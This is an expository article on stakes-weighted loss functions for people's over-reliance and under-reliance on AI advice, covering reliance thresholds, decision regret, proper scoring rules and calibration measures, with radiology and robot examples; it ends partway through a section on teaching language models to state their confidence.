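# Stakes-weighted loss functions for over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice

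## Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice

People over-rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they follow advice they should have rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject advice they should have followed. Psychologists, computer scientists and decision theorists study both, mostly in settings where the AI recommends an answer and a human makes the final decision. A stakes-weighted loss function scores a person's trust in such a system by its effect on their decisions, giving more weight to mistakes with more serious consequences.

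Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray to decide whether the patient needs a follow-up CT scan, and an AI labels the same image "Normal" or "Abnormal". A cancer goes unnoticed if the radiologist accepts a mistaken "Normal", and a healthy patient has an unnecessary scan if the radiologist overrides a correct one.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, studied this decision using 90 X-rays and a sham AI whose labels the researchers had chosen. Four of the X-rays showed lung cancer but carried the label "Normal". The five radiologists in the analysis missed 2.7% of these cancers without any AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false label, depending on how the researchers presented it. When eight healthy X-rays carried a false "Abnormal" label, needless follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.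 This was a small pilot with wide margins of error, but in every version of the experiment false alarms rose by more percentage points than missed cancers did. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the false alarms were the bigger problem.

The stakes of a task are how bad it would be to follow wrong advice and how bad it would be to reject right advice. Medicine has a way to measure how bad one error is relative to another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

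### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability, written p, is the actual probability that the AI's advice is right in a given kind of case. Trust, written q, is the user's belief about that probability. Reliance is acting on the advice. A radiologist who thinks the software gets nine images out of ten right has a trust of 0.9, and relies on the software if they then skip the scan on its advice.

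The phrase "a given kind of case" matters because reliability can differ between kinds of case. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mention a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. Its reliability is much lower in snow than across all photographs. A user who can tell the cases apart can go by the reliability for each kind of case instead of the overall figure.

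Treating trust as a belief is narrower than the usual practice. In *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their scheme, beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if time and circumstances allow. Treating trust as a belief lets us write it as a probability and compare it with p.

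On either definition, people's trust in advice may not match their reliance on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still sees the adviser's advice as the best option. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The researchers attributed this to different social factors driving the students' reliance and their trust. So correcting someone's trust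 in AI will not necessarily correct their reliance on it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. Suppose a user is 70% sure of the AI's label on each of 100 X-rays. The user is calibrated if about 70 of the labels turn out to be right. In that case, being 90% sure would have been too much trust, and 50% too little. A user can be calibrated on average but still misjudge the AI on particular kinds of images. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of clear images and 45% of cluttered ones, and the set contains equal numbers of each. A user who is 70% sure of every label matches the overall frequency but trusts the AI far too little on the clear images and far too much on the cluttered ones. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability.

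A loss function assigns larger numbers to worse mistakes. One simple loss for trust is (q − p)², the squared gap between the user's trust q and the AI's reliability p. If the AI's reliability is 0.7, a user with a trust of 0.9 and a user with a trust of 0.5 both have a loss of 0.04.

### Two meanings of over-reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) reports a common definition of over-reliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. These are two different ideas, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating them as one.

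Over-reliance and under-reliance can be defined by outcome or by expected loss. Under the first definition, a user over-relies when they accept advice that turns out to be wrong, and under-relies when they reject advice that turns out to be right. Under the second, regardless of the outcome, a user over-relies when they follow advice even though ignoring it had the lower expected loss, and under-relies when they reject advice even though following it had the lower expected loss.

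In the X-ray decision, suppose that a missed cancer is as bad as twenty needless scans, and that "Normal" labels on a certain kind of image are right 99% of the time. Following the label has an expected loss of 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 needless scans. Overriding it has an expected loss of 0.99 needless scans, because 99% of these patients don't have cancer, so the radiologist should follow the label. In about one in a hundred of these images, the patient will have cancer, and judged by the outcome the radiologist will have over-relied on the label, even though following it was the best decision given what they knew.

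Now lower the reliability to 90%. Following the label costs 0.1 × 20, or 2 scans, against 0.9 for overriding it, so a radiologist who follows it is over-relying on every image. After the fact, nine out of ten of those decisions will look fine. (Somewhere between 90% and 99% lies the reliance threshold, the reliability above which following the advice is worthwhile.)

Fok and Weld drew much the same distinction between "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance, and their objections to grading by outcome are hard to answer. They point out that it would make seeing the best doctor in the world inappropriate if the treatment then failed. If two loan applications were identical and the AI made the same prediction for both, accepting the prediction would be appropriate for the borrower who repays and inappropriate for the one who defaults. Similarly, someone who is right 60% of the time and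 follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time would be judged to have relied on it inappropriately on the rare occasion when it errs.

They propose accepting the advice when the AI is expected to outperform the human. Under this rule, luck no longer affects how a decision is judged, but the rule compares only the chances of being right and ignores how serious the errors are. A radiologist who is right less than 90% of the time would defer to the 90% reliable label and miss too many cancers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, include payoffs in the definition.

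Judging after the fact has the advantage of requiring only an answer key, whereas calculating expected cost requires an estimate of p for each kind of case. And when an AI's errors follow a pattern that people could spot, accepting wrong advice often does reflect a lapse in judgment. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues restrict their analysis to tasks with many such errors. Random errors lower the user's score even though nobody can avoid them.

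### From misuse and disuse to current measures

Concern about over-reliance and under-reliance predates modern AI. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the study of calibrated trust to the 1980s, when computerized decision aids and nuclear plant safety were pressing concerns, and to a model of trust between people and machines that Muir published in 1987. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard vocabulary. They used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglect of automation, and found that false alarms commonly caused it. Designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event was, and operators stopped paying attention. Research in 1997 was therefore already considering the balance between two kinds of error, but as a matter of machine design.

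Lee and See argued that misuse and disuse depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the automation can do. Their examples of misuse were pilots who let an autopilot crash their Airbus A320 and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse was some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Disuse like this gets less attention than accidents do, and the imbalance has lasted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured over-reliance as such, and eight measured under-reliance.

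The review also shows that studies agree little on what to measure, though all of them judge reliance after the fact. Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, that users' final decisions should match the AI's advice when it is right and differ from it when it is wrong. Ten others also looked at what the user thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two asked whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. Studies can therefore classify the same trial differently. Under the traditional view, a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied. Studies that look for a change of mind leave that trial out, because the AI may have had no influence on it.

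The measures that use the person's initial answer come from Schemmer and colleagues. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. When the AI merely agrees with someone, an observer cannot tell reliance from coincidence, so only disagreements count:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
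- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to their own answer.

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations of the advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 38.87% and RSR hardly changed. The researchers interpreted the low RAIR as a "severe share of under-reliance" and the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

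Both readings are doubtful. An RSR of about 72% means that people switched to wrong advice in 28% of the relevant cases, and they switched to right advice in 30%, so they mostly kept their own answers and barely distinguished right advice from wrong. The researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, while participants working alone were right on 55.5%. For someone who could not tell good advice from bad, ignoring it was the better policy. What counts as under-reliance after the fact was therefore mostly sensible in terms of expected loss, although the participants could not have known this because they had no figures for the AI's accuracy.

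Scores can mislead in the other direction when the AI is good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials, and "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the fullest. Participants followed the AI more often, which raises the score by itself, but they did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

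### Error counts and harm

In the hotel-review experiment, participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer. Either kind of error therefore cost them 12 cents, so counting errors was equivalent to measuring the loss. Few decisions outside a laboratory have equal losses for both kinds of error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) applied RAIR and RSR to lay people who used an AI to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. Rejecting a correct diagnosis of dengue lowers a person's RAIR as much as rejecting a correct diagnosis of a cold.

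Measuring the gap between trust and reliability doesn't solve this. In the X-ray example, suppose a missed cancer is as bad as twenty scans. If the "Normal" label is right 70% of the time and the radiologist believes 90%, the belief is badly off but does no harm, because the radiologist should order the scan at either figure. If the label is right 94% of the time and the radiologist believes 97%, the gap is tiny, but it makes them skip a scan they should have ordered.

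*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it first. It measures both over-reliance, judged after the fact, and regret, the payoff users lost compared with the best choice available. Even a perfectly calibrated user shows some over-reliance when it is judged after the fact. If accepting the answer is the best choice and the AI is right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, the user's expected over-reliance is 0.15 and their regret is zero.

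In the simulation, over-reliance was highest (0.280) when a poor AI worked on hard tasks, where regret was 0.167. With a good AI on hard tasks, over-reliance was much lower (0.119), but regret was the highest of all (0.441). Users of the poor AI accepted many bad answers, but this did them little harm because they would have done badly alone too. Users of the good AI deferred to it even where their own answer would have been better. Someone who looked only at over-reliance would try to help users of the poor AI first, even though users of the good AI had more than twice as much regret.

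## How a decision's costs become a loss on trust

The stakes of a decision are two costs, C_o for following wrong advice and C_u for rejecting right advice. Each is the user's loss from making the mistake minus the loss they would have had from acting correctly.

Each of these costs is a difference between two losses, because some loss can occur whatever the user does. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017), a philosophy paper on the practical value of accurate beliefs, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. Alice loses at least 1 whenever it rains, so Levinstein subtracts 1 from both rainy outcomes. The remaining losses are 3 for being caught without an umbrella and 2 for carrying one needlessly. If Alice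 acts on a forecast of rain, C_o is 2 and C_u is 3.

### The reliance threshold

A user with trust q believes that the advice is wrong with probability 1 − q. They therefore expect to lose (1 − q) × C_o by following it, and q × C_u by rejecting it. Following is at least as good as rejecting when

(1 − q) × C_o ≤ q × C_u,

which rearranges to

q ≥ C_o / (C_o + C_u).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, t. Alice should take the umbrella if she thinks the forecast has at least a 2/5 chance of being right. In the X-ray example, where a missed cancer is as bad as twenty needless scans, the threshold for a "Normal" label is 20/21, or about 95.2%.

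The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so two decisions can have the same threshold but very different stakes. Levinstein compares this to blackjack, where a hand has the same probabilities at a $1 table and a $1,000 table but matters far more at the $1,000 table. A loss on trust therefore needs both the threshold and the total stakes, C_o + C_u, for each decision.

### Decision regret

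Users decide on the basis of q, but their results depend on p. Suppose p is below the threshold and q is above it, so that the user over-relies. Following the advice costs them (1 − p) × C_o on average, and rejecting it would have cost p × C_u. The difference is

(1 − p) × C_o − p × C_u = C_o − p × (C_o + C_u) = (C_o + C_u) × (t − p).

If p is above the threshold and q is below it, the user under-relies, and the same subtraction in reverse gives (C_o + C_u) × (p − t). If p and q are on the same side, the user does exactly what they would have done had they known p, and loses nothing. So decision regret is:

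- zero, if q and p lie on the same side of t;
- (C_o + C_u) × |p − t|, if they lie on opposite sides.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for machine-learning models that output probabilities. The paper also points out that a badly calibrated model can still have zero regret if its probabilities lead to the right decision every time.

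Trust affects regret only through whether it is above or below the threshold. The size of the regret depends on how far p is from the threshold. When the AI is almost reliable enough to follow, following it by mistake causes very little regret.

### A bottle, a fish can and a wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a task with explicit payoffs, in which a person and a robot clear a table together. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it act or steps in and moves the object. Dropping a sealed water bottle does no harm, but a dropped can of fish spills and a dropped wine glass breaks. The person relies on the robot by letting it act, and p is the probability that the robot succeeds.

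| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts and succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot acts and fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C_u (stepping in needlessly) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C_o (letting the robot fail) | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total stakes | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Reliance threshold | 0 | 2/3 | 0.75 |

Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time with every object, but a person believes it succeeds 80% of the time. They let it take the wine glass because 0.8 is above 0.75. On average this earns 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6, whereas stepping in would have earned 0, so their regret is 0.6. The formula gives the same result, 12 × (0.75 − 0.7) = 0.6.

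This person has no regret about the can, since 0.7 and 0.8 are both above 2/3. Someone who believes the robot succeeds only half the time steps in for both the can and the glass. That is correct for the glass, but for the can it gives them a regret of 6 × (0.7 − 2/3), or 0.2. Neither person has any regret about the bottle, because they lose nothing by letting the robot try.

Over the three objects, the trusting person has a regret of 0.6 and the distrustful person 0.2. Squared error ranks them in the opposite order, with 0.01 for the trusting person's trust of 0.8 and 0.04 for the distrustful person's trust of 0.5.

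The calculation assumes that people always take the action that looks better to them. Chen and colleagues instead model the choice as probabilistic. Their model converts a person's score on a trust questionnaire into a belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object, then uses that belief to calculate the expected payoff x of letting the robot act. The person lets it act with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For the glass, a belief of 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 0.6 and a 65% chance of letting the robot act, while a belief of 0.7 gives −0.6 and a 35% chance. In this model, people become gradually more likely to rely on the robot as their trust rises, instead of switching suddenly at a belief of 0.75.

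### False positives and false negatives

The cost of over-relying on a diagnostic AI depends on what the AI advised. Suppose a missed disease costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1. Following a wrong "healthy" label then costs 3, because the disease is missed, while following a wrong "ill" label costs only 1.

| AI's advice | Following it when it is wrong | Rejecting it when it is right | Reliance threshold |
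|---|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | Missed disease (3) | False alarm (1) | 0.75 |
| "Ill" | False alarm (1) | Missed disease (3) | 0.25 |

Research on forecasts and classifiers usually assigns costs to false positives and false negatives. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scale these costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The best choice is then to act as if the event will happen when its probability is at least c. For example, if c is 1/4, a doctor should treat a patient as ill when the chance of illness is at least 25%.

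This rule about patients produces both thresholds in the table. When the AI's label is "ill", the chance of illness equals the AI's reliability, so the reliability threshold is 0.25. When the label is "healthy", the chance of illness is one minus the reliability, which is below 25% only if the reliability is above 0.75.

A blanket weight such as "over-reliance is three times as bad as under-reliance" is therefore wrong for one of this AI's two labels. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time whichever label it gives. A user with a trust of 0.8 in both labels follows "healthy" labels that they should reject, and has a regret of 4 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.6 on each. A user with a trust of 0.2 in both rejects "ill" labels that they should follow, and has a regret of 4 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 1.4 on each. Too little trust is the worse mistake here because missed diseases are so bad.

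An unweighted count of errors sets the two costs equal, which puts the threshold at 0.5 for both labels. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy, the share of correct answers, was the most common metric at two of them.

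### Averaging over many decisions

A proper scoring rule is a loss on stated probabilities whose expected value is lowest when a person states the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a higher expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

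Decision regret for a single decision is proper, because a user whose trust equals p always has zero regret. But it isn't strictly proper. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time with wine glasses, trust values of 0.76 and 0.99 both give zero regret.

Few people form a belief for just one decision, though. Levinstein describes someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain, who may later have to decide whether to bring an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. They don't yet know which of these decisions they will face, so they can evaluate their belief by its average loss over all of them.

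To see what this average looks like, set the total stakes to 1 and make every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely. Say that p is 0.7 and q is 0.8. The user acts wrongly only if the threshold lands between these two numbers, which happens with probability 0.1. When it does, it is 0.05 away from p on average. The average regret is therefore 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. For any p and q, the same steps give

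|q − p| × |q − p| / 2 = (q − p)² / 2,

which is half the squared error. Squared error is therefore the right loss for a user who has no idea which decisions are coming and expects the same total stakes in all of them. Doubling the gap between trust and reliability quadruples the loss, because the user errs at twice as many thresholds and the average error costs twice as much.

Nobody observes p directly, but the same averaging works on outcomes. With total stakes of 1, C_o equals t and C_u equals 1 − t. When the advice turns out wrong, the user incurs a cost of t at every threshold up to q, and these costs add up to q²/2. When the advice turns out right, the cost is 1 − t at every threshold above q, which adds up to (1 − q)²/2. Both results are half the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic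 and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the costs and gets the Brier score exactly. The costs that Flores and colleagues use imply the factor of one half, although they equate the Brier score with the average itself.

Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that this works for all proper scoring rules, not just the Brier score. If each threshold t has a nonnegative weight w(t), the average regret is the integral of |t − p| × w(t) over the thresholds between p and q. Any such weights give a proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule, with some technical exceptions, comes from such weights. The rule is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight.

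Levinstein explains what the weights mean. The weight on a threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the total stakes to expect in such a decision. A rare decision with huge stakes can therefore count as much as a common one with small stakes. Familiar scoring rules correspond to different expectations about the decisions ahead:

- Equal weights give half the Brier score.
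- Weights of 1 / (t × (1 − t)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score. The loss is −ln(q) if the advice is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.
- Weights that are largest around 0.5 give the spherical score, which suits users who mostly need to know whether the advice is more likely right than wrong.
- Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the regret for a single decision.

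None of these scores will match a real person's decisions exactly. Levinstein uses the example of a person's belief that their house will burn down in the next year. Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 justify very different insurance premiums, so the logarithmic score is roughly appropriate in that range. But probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in ten million lead to the same behavior, and the logarithmic score still gives the difference substantial weight.

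Assel and colleagues similarly argued in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would find plausible. To avoid this, Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. If radiologists' thresholds for following a "Normal" label all lay between 90% and 98%, this kind of loss would be the same for a trust of 0.5 and a trust of 0.8, since both lead to a scan.

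The choice of weights can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who each forecast the same 21 world events. They used a family of weights with two adjustable parameters, including a version centered on 0.75, the threshold for the wine glass. The person who ranked first under that version ranked sixth by the Brier score. Another person ranked third by the Brier score and last by the logarithmic score.

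Ten forecasters is a small group, but a larger comparison of 624 people had a similar result. The crowd's average forecast beat 519 of them by the Brier score, but only 333 when the weight was concentrated on low thresholds. All of these rules are strictly proper, so they reward honest beliefs, but they can still rank the same forecasters differently.

### Asymmetric losses that still reward true beliefs

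A loss can treat too much trust and too little trust differently and still leave the user best off believing the truth. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) shows this with a family of rules developed to measure forecasters' skill, not trust in machines.

Under the usual scoring rules, a calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score at a probability of one half. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, has an average Brier score of 0.09. Someone who forecasts 50% every day, in a place where it rains every other day, has a worse score of 0.25, though neither forecaster has shown any skill. Gneiting and Raftery's 2004 technical report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, cites Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately.

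Winkler's rules compare a forecast with a baseline probability b, such as the local frequency of rain. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) writes out the logarithmic version. The version with squared errors has the same form:

score = [(y − b)² − (y − q)²] / D,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. The divisor D is (1 − b)² when q is above the baseline and b² when it is not. A forecast equal to the baseline always scores 0, and a forecast made with certainty that turns out right scores 1.

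To apply this to trust, let the event be that the AI's advice is right, and let the baseline be the AI's overall record, say 0.75. Suppose its reliability in the kind of case at hand is also 0.75. A user whose trust is 0.85 then loses 0.01 / 0.0625, or 0.16, on average, while a user whose trust is 0.65 loses 0.01 / 0.5625, or about 0.018. The loss from trusting the AI ten points too much is nine times the loss from trusting it ten points too little, but the average loss is still smallest when trust is exactly 0.75.

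The same holds for any reliability p. The numerator's expected value is (p − b)² − (p − q)². If the user's trust q is on the same side of the baseline b as p, the denominator stays fixed and the expected score is highest at q = p. If q is on the other side, it is further from p than b is, so the expected score is negative. The expected score at q = p is never negative, so moving q across the baseline can't improve on it.

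Winkler's squared-error rule is also one of Schervish's weighted averages. With a baseline of 0.75, it gives each threshold above 0.75 nine times the weight of each one below. A user with slightly too much trust therefore makes mistakes in more heavily weighted decisions than a user with slightly too little.

A scoring rule for earthquake forecasts in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) is asymmetric in a different way. A forecaster who gives an earthquake a probability of q always receives 1 − q, and loses the natural logarithm of 1/q if the earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten reduces the reward by almost a tenth, but cuts the penalty for an earthquake from about 13.8 to 2.3. The forecaster again does best by giving the true probability.

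### Penalizing the gap itself

Another way to make a loss asymmetric is to start from the gap between trust and reliability and charge more for it in one direction. A gap-penalty loss has the form

- a × (q − p)², if q is above p;
- b × (p − q)², if q is below p,

where a and b are now the penalty rates for too much and too little trust. Some versions use the plain distance instead of its square. If a designer thinks over-reliance is three times as bad as under-reliance, they might set a to 3 and b to 1. With a reliability of 0.7, a trust of 0.8 would then have a loss of 0.03, and a trust of 0.6 would have a loss of 0.01.

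This formula doesn't include the person's decision. Suppose a robot succeeds with wine glasses 70% of the time. If a person's trust in it rises from 0.74 to 0.76, the gap penalty rises from about 0.005 to about 0.011, but their decision regret rises from 0 to 0.6 because they now let the robot take the glass. If their trust then rises to 0.95, the gap penalty rises to about 0.19, but their regret doesn't change.

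A gap penalty and one of Winkler's rules can both penalize too much trust more than too little, but Winkler's asymmetry is confined to the baseline. With a baseline of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.3, Winkler's rule assigns the same loss to trust that is ten points too high as to trust that is ten points too low. Under the gap penalty, trust that is too high incurs three times the loss of an equal shortfall at every reliability.

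No weighting of decisions could produce that pattern, because thresholds just above 0.3 would need three times the weight of those just below it. The same would hold at 0.31, 0.32 and every other value, so the weights would have to triple endlessly. A gap penalty with unequal rates therefore isn't the average regret from any collection of decisions with fixed costs. The penalty is still lowest at q = p when the user knows p, but a user who is unsure of p can reduce the expected penalty by shifting trust away from their best estimate.

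## The case for calibrated beliefs, with stakes left to the user

An adviser that gives accurate probabilities doesn't need to know what is at stake for its users. Each user can compare the probability with their own reliance threshold to decide whether to follow the advice.

Patients with different stakes can use the same calibrated probability to make the right decision. Suppose an AI labels an X-ray "Normal" with 92% confidence, and labels given that confidence are right 92% of the time. One patient considers a missed cancer as bad as twenty needless scans. They should skip the scan only if the label has more than a 95.2% chance of being right, so they should have the scan. Another patient considers a missed cancer only four times as bad as a needless scan. Their threshold is 80%, so they should skip the scan.

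Suppose the AI's designers worry about missed cancers and make it report 75% instead. The cautious patient still has the scan, but now the other patient has it too, with a regret of 5 × (0.92 − 0.8), or 0.6 needless scans. Because decision regret is a proper loss, no patient does better with the false figure than with the true one, whatever their threshold.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the probabilities needn't come from the best possible forecaster. If someone should take an umbrella whenever the true chance of rain is at least 10%, they should use the same threshold when they have only a calibrated forecast, even if a better forecaster could distinguish more of the wet days from the dry ones.

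Users also don't need to tell the adviser their stakes. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies forecasts that let users facing a given family of decisions correctly estimate their own expected losses. With such forecasts, a user who chooses the best action for their own stakes expects to lose no more than if they had chosen as any other user would, so they would have nothing to gain by lying if the adviser asked about their stakes.

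### Measuring the cost of miscalibration

Few advisers are perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much they lose when the probabilities are somewhat off. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average, over all forecasts, of the distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency among forecasts with that same stated probability.

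*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can exaggerate the harm from miscalibration. In its example, half of all forecasts give a 40% chance of rain and half give 60%. It rains on 20% of the "40%" days and 80% of the "60%" days. Every forecast is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices if the forecasts were 20% and 80%, so the miscalibration does them no harm.

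Hu and Wu's Calibration Fixed Decision Loss is the average payoff the user would gain in one particular task if the observed frequency replaced each forecast. For a choice between two actions, this is the average decision regret, with the forecast as q and the observed frequency as p.

Their main measure, Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), is the largest such loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit is necessary because doubling a task's payoffs doubles the loss.

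The same rain forecasts do cause harm in other tasks. Suppose the user earns 1 for making the right choice about the umbrella and 0 for the wrong one, but can also stay at home and earn 0.61 in any weather. A user who trusts the forecasts expects to earn 0.6 by going out without the umbrella on a "40%" day or with it on a "60%" day, so they always stay at home. With accurate forecasts they would have gone out every day and earned 0.8 on average, so they lose 0.19. If staying at home earns only slightly more than 0.6, the loss is almost 0.2. No task with payoffs between 0 and 1 can cause a loss greater than 0.2, so the CDL of these forecasts is 0.2.

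For any set of forecasts, the two measures satisfy

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound formally supports leaving stakes to the user, because an adviser that reduces its ECE to nearly zero also reduces the loss from miscalibration to nearly zero in every task. The lower bound allows the loss to be far smaller than the ECE. For example, suppose 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 probability levels and each is 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008, because a user with a single threshold is misled at only one of the 100 levels, where the threshold falls between the forecast and the truth.

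Hu and Wu also give a forecasting algorithm that uses no information about anyone's payoffs. Its expected CDL after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to log T / √T, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. No algorithm can guarantee that ECE will shrink as quickly.

These guarantees are relative to the size of the payoffs, so users with a lot to lose can still have large regret. In the X-ray example, the total stakes are 21 needless scans. Suppose the AI gives every "Normal" label a probability just above the 95.2% threshold, but the labels are right three percentage points less often. The ECE is only 0.03, but the regret from following the labels is about 21 × 0.03, or 0.63 needless scans per image. By comparison, scanning everyone would lead to at most one needless scan per image. An adviser accurate enough for most users may therefore not be accurate enough for those with the highest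 stakes.

### Weaker and narrower guarantees

U-calibration error, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, also takes the worst case over all tasks. It measures what users would gain from replacing all the forecasts with the overall average, which is a less demanding comparison than CDL's measure of what they would gain from correcting every forecast.

Hu and Wu show the difference with a forecaster who says 25% before every dry day and 75% before every wet day, with equal numbers of each. A user with a threshold of 20% carries an umbrella every day, although it never rains on the "25%" days. They would have done the same if the forecast had always been 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. The CDL is well above zero because correcting "25%" to 0% would let the user leave the umbrella at home on dry days.

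Most advisers fall somewhere between serving one known task and serving every conceivable task. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes a measure for these cases, called utility calibration. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a payoff to each combination of forecast and outcome. The user calculates the expected payoff from each forecast. The error is the largest gap between average expected and actual payoffs over any range of expected payoffs, with each gap weighted by how often forecasts fall in that range. For a set of users with different utility functions, the measure is the largest error for any of them.

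The rain example shows how utility calibration error differs from regret. The user with a threshold of 50% always makes the right choice about the umbrella, so their regret is zero. But they expect a payoff of 0.6 and get 0.8, so their utility calibration error is 0.2. That error could still matter if they had to decide whether to go out at all. Hegazy and colleagues prioritize reliable payoff estimates over optimal decisions so that users can recognize when to expect a poor result.

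They also prove a guarantee for users who act only when their expected payoff is above some cutoff. Rescaling the expected payoffs without changing their order could reduce such a user's expected loss by at most twice the utility calibration error. Utility calibration remains feasible to check when there are many possible outcomes, whereas decision calibration becomes impractical to measure.

None of these measures guarantees that a forecast is informative. Gopalan and Hu point out that always forecasting the average is perfectly calibrated. A stronger property, multicalibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as patients with a particular medical history.

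### Teaching language models to state their confidence

A language model often gives advice in several paragraphs that contain many claims and no probabilities. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for such text by its effect on the reader. A model is linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

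The training method had two stages. First, the researchers sampled many answers to the same request from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and had another language model summarize them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the samples. They trained Llama to write like these summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's text to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

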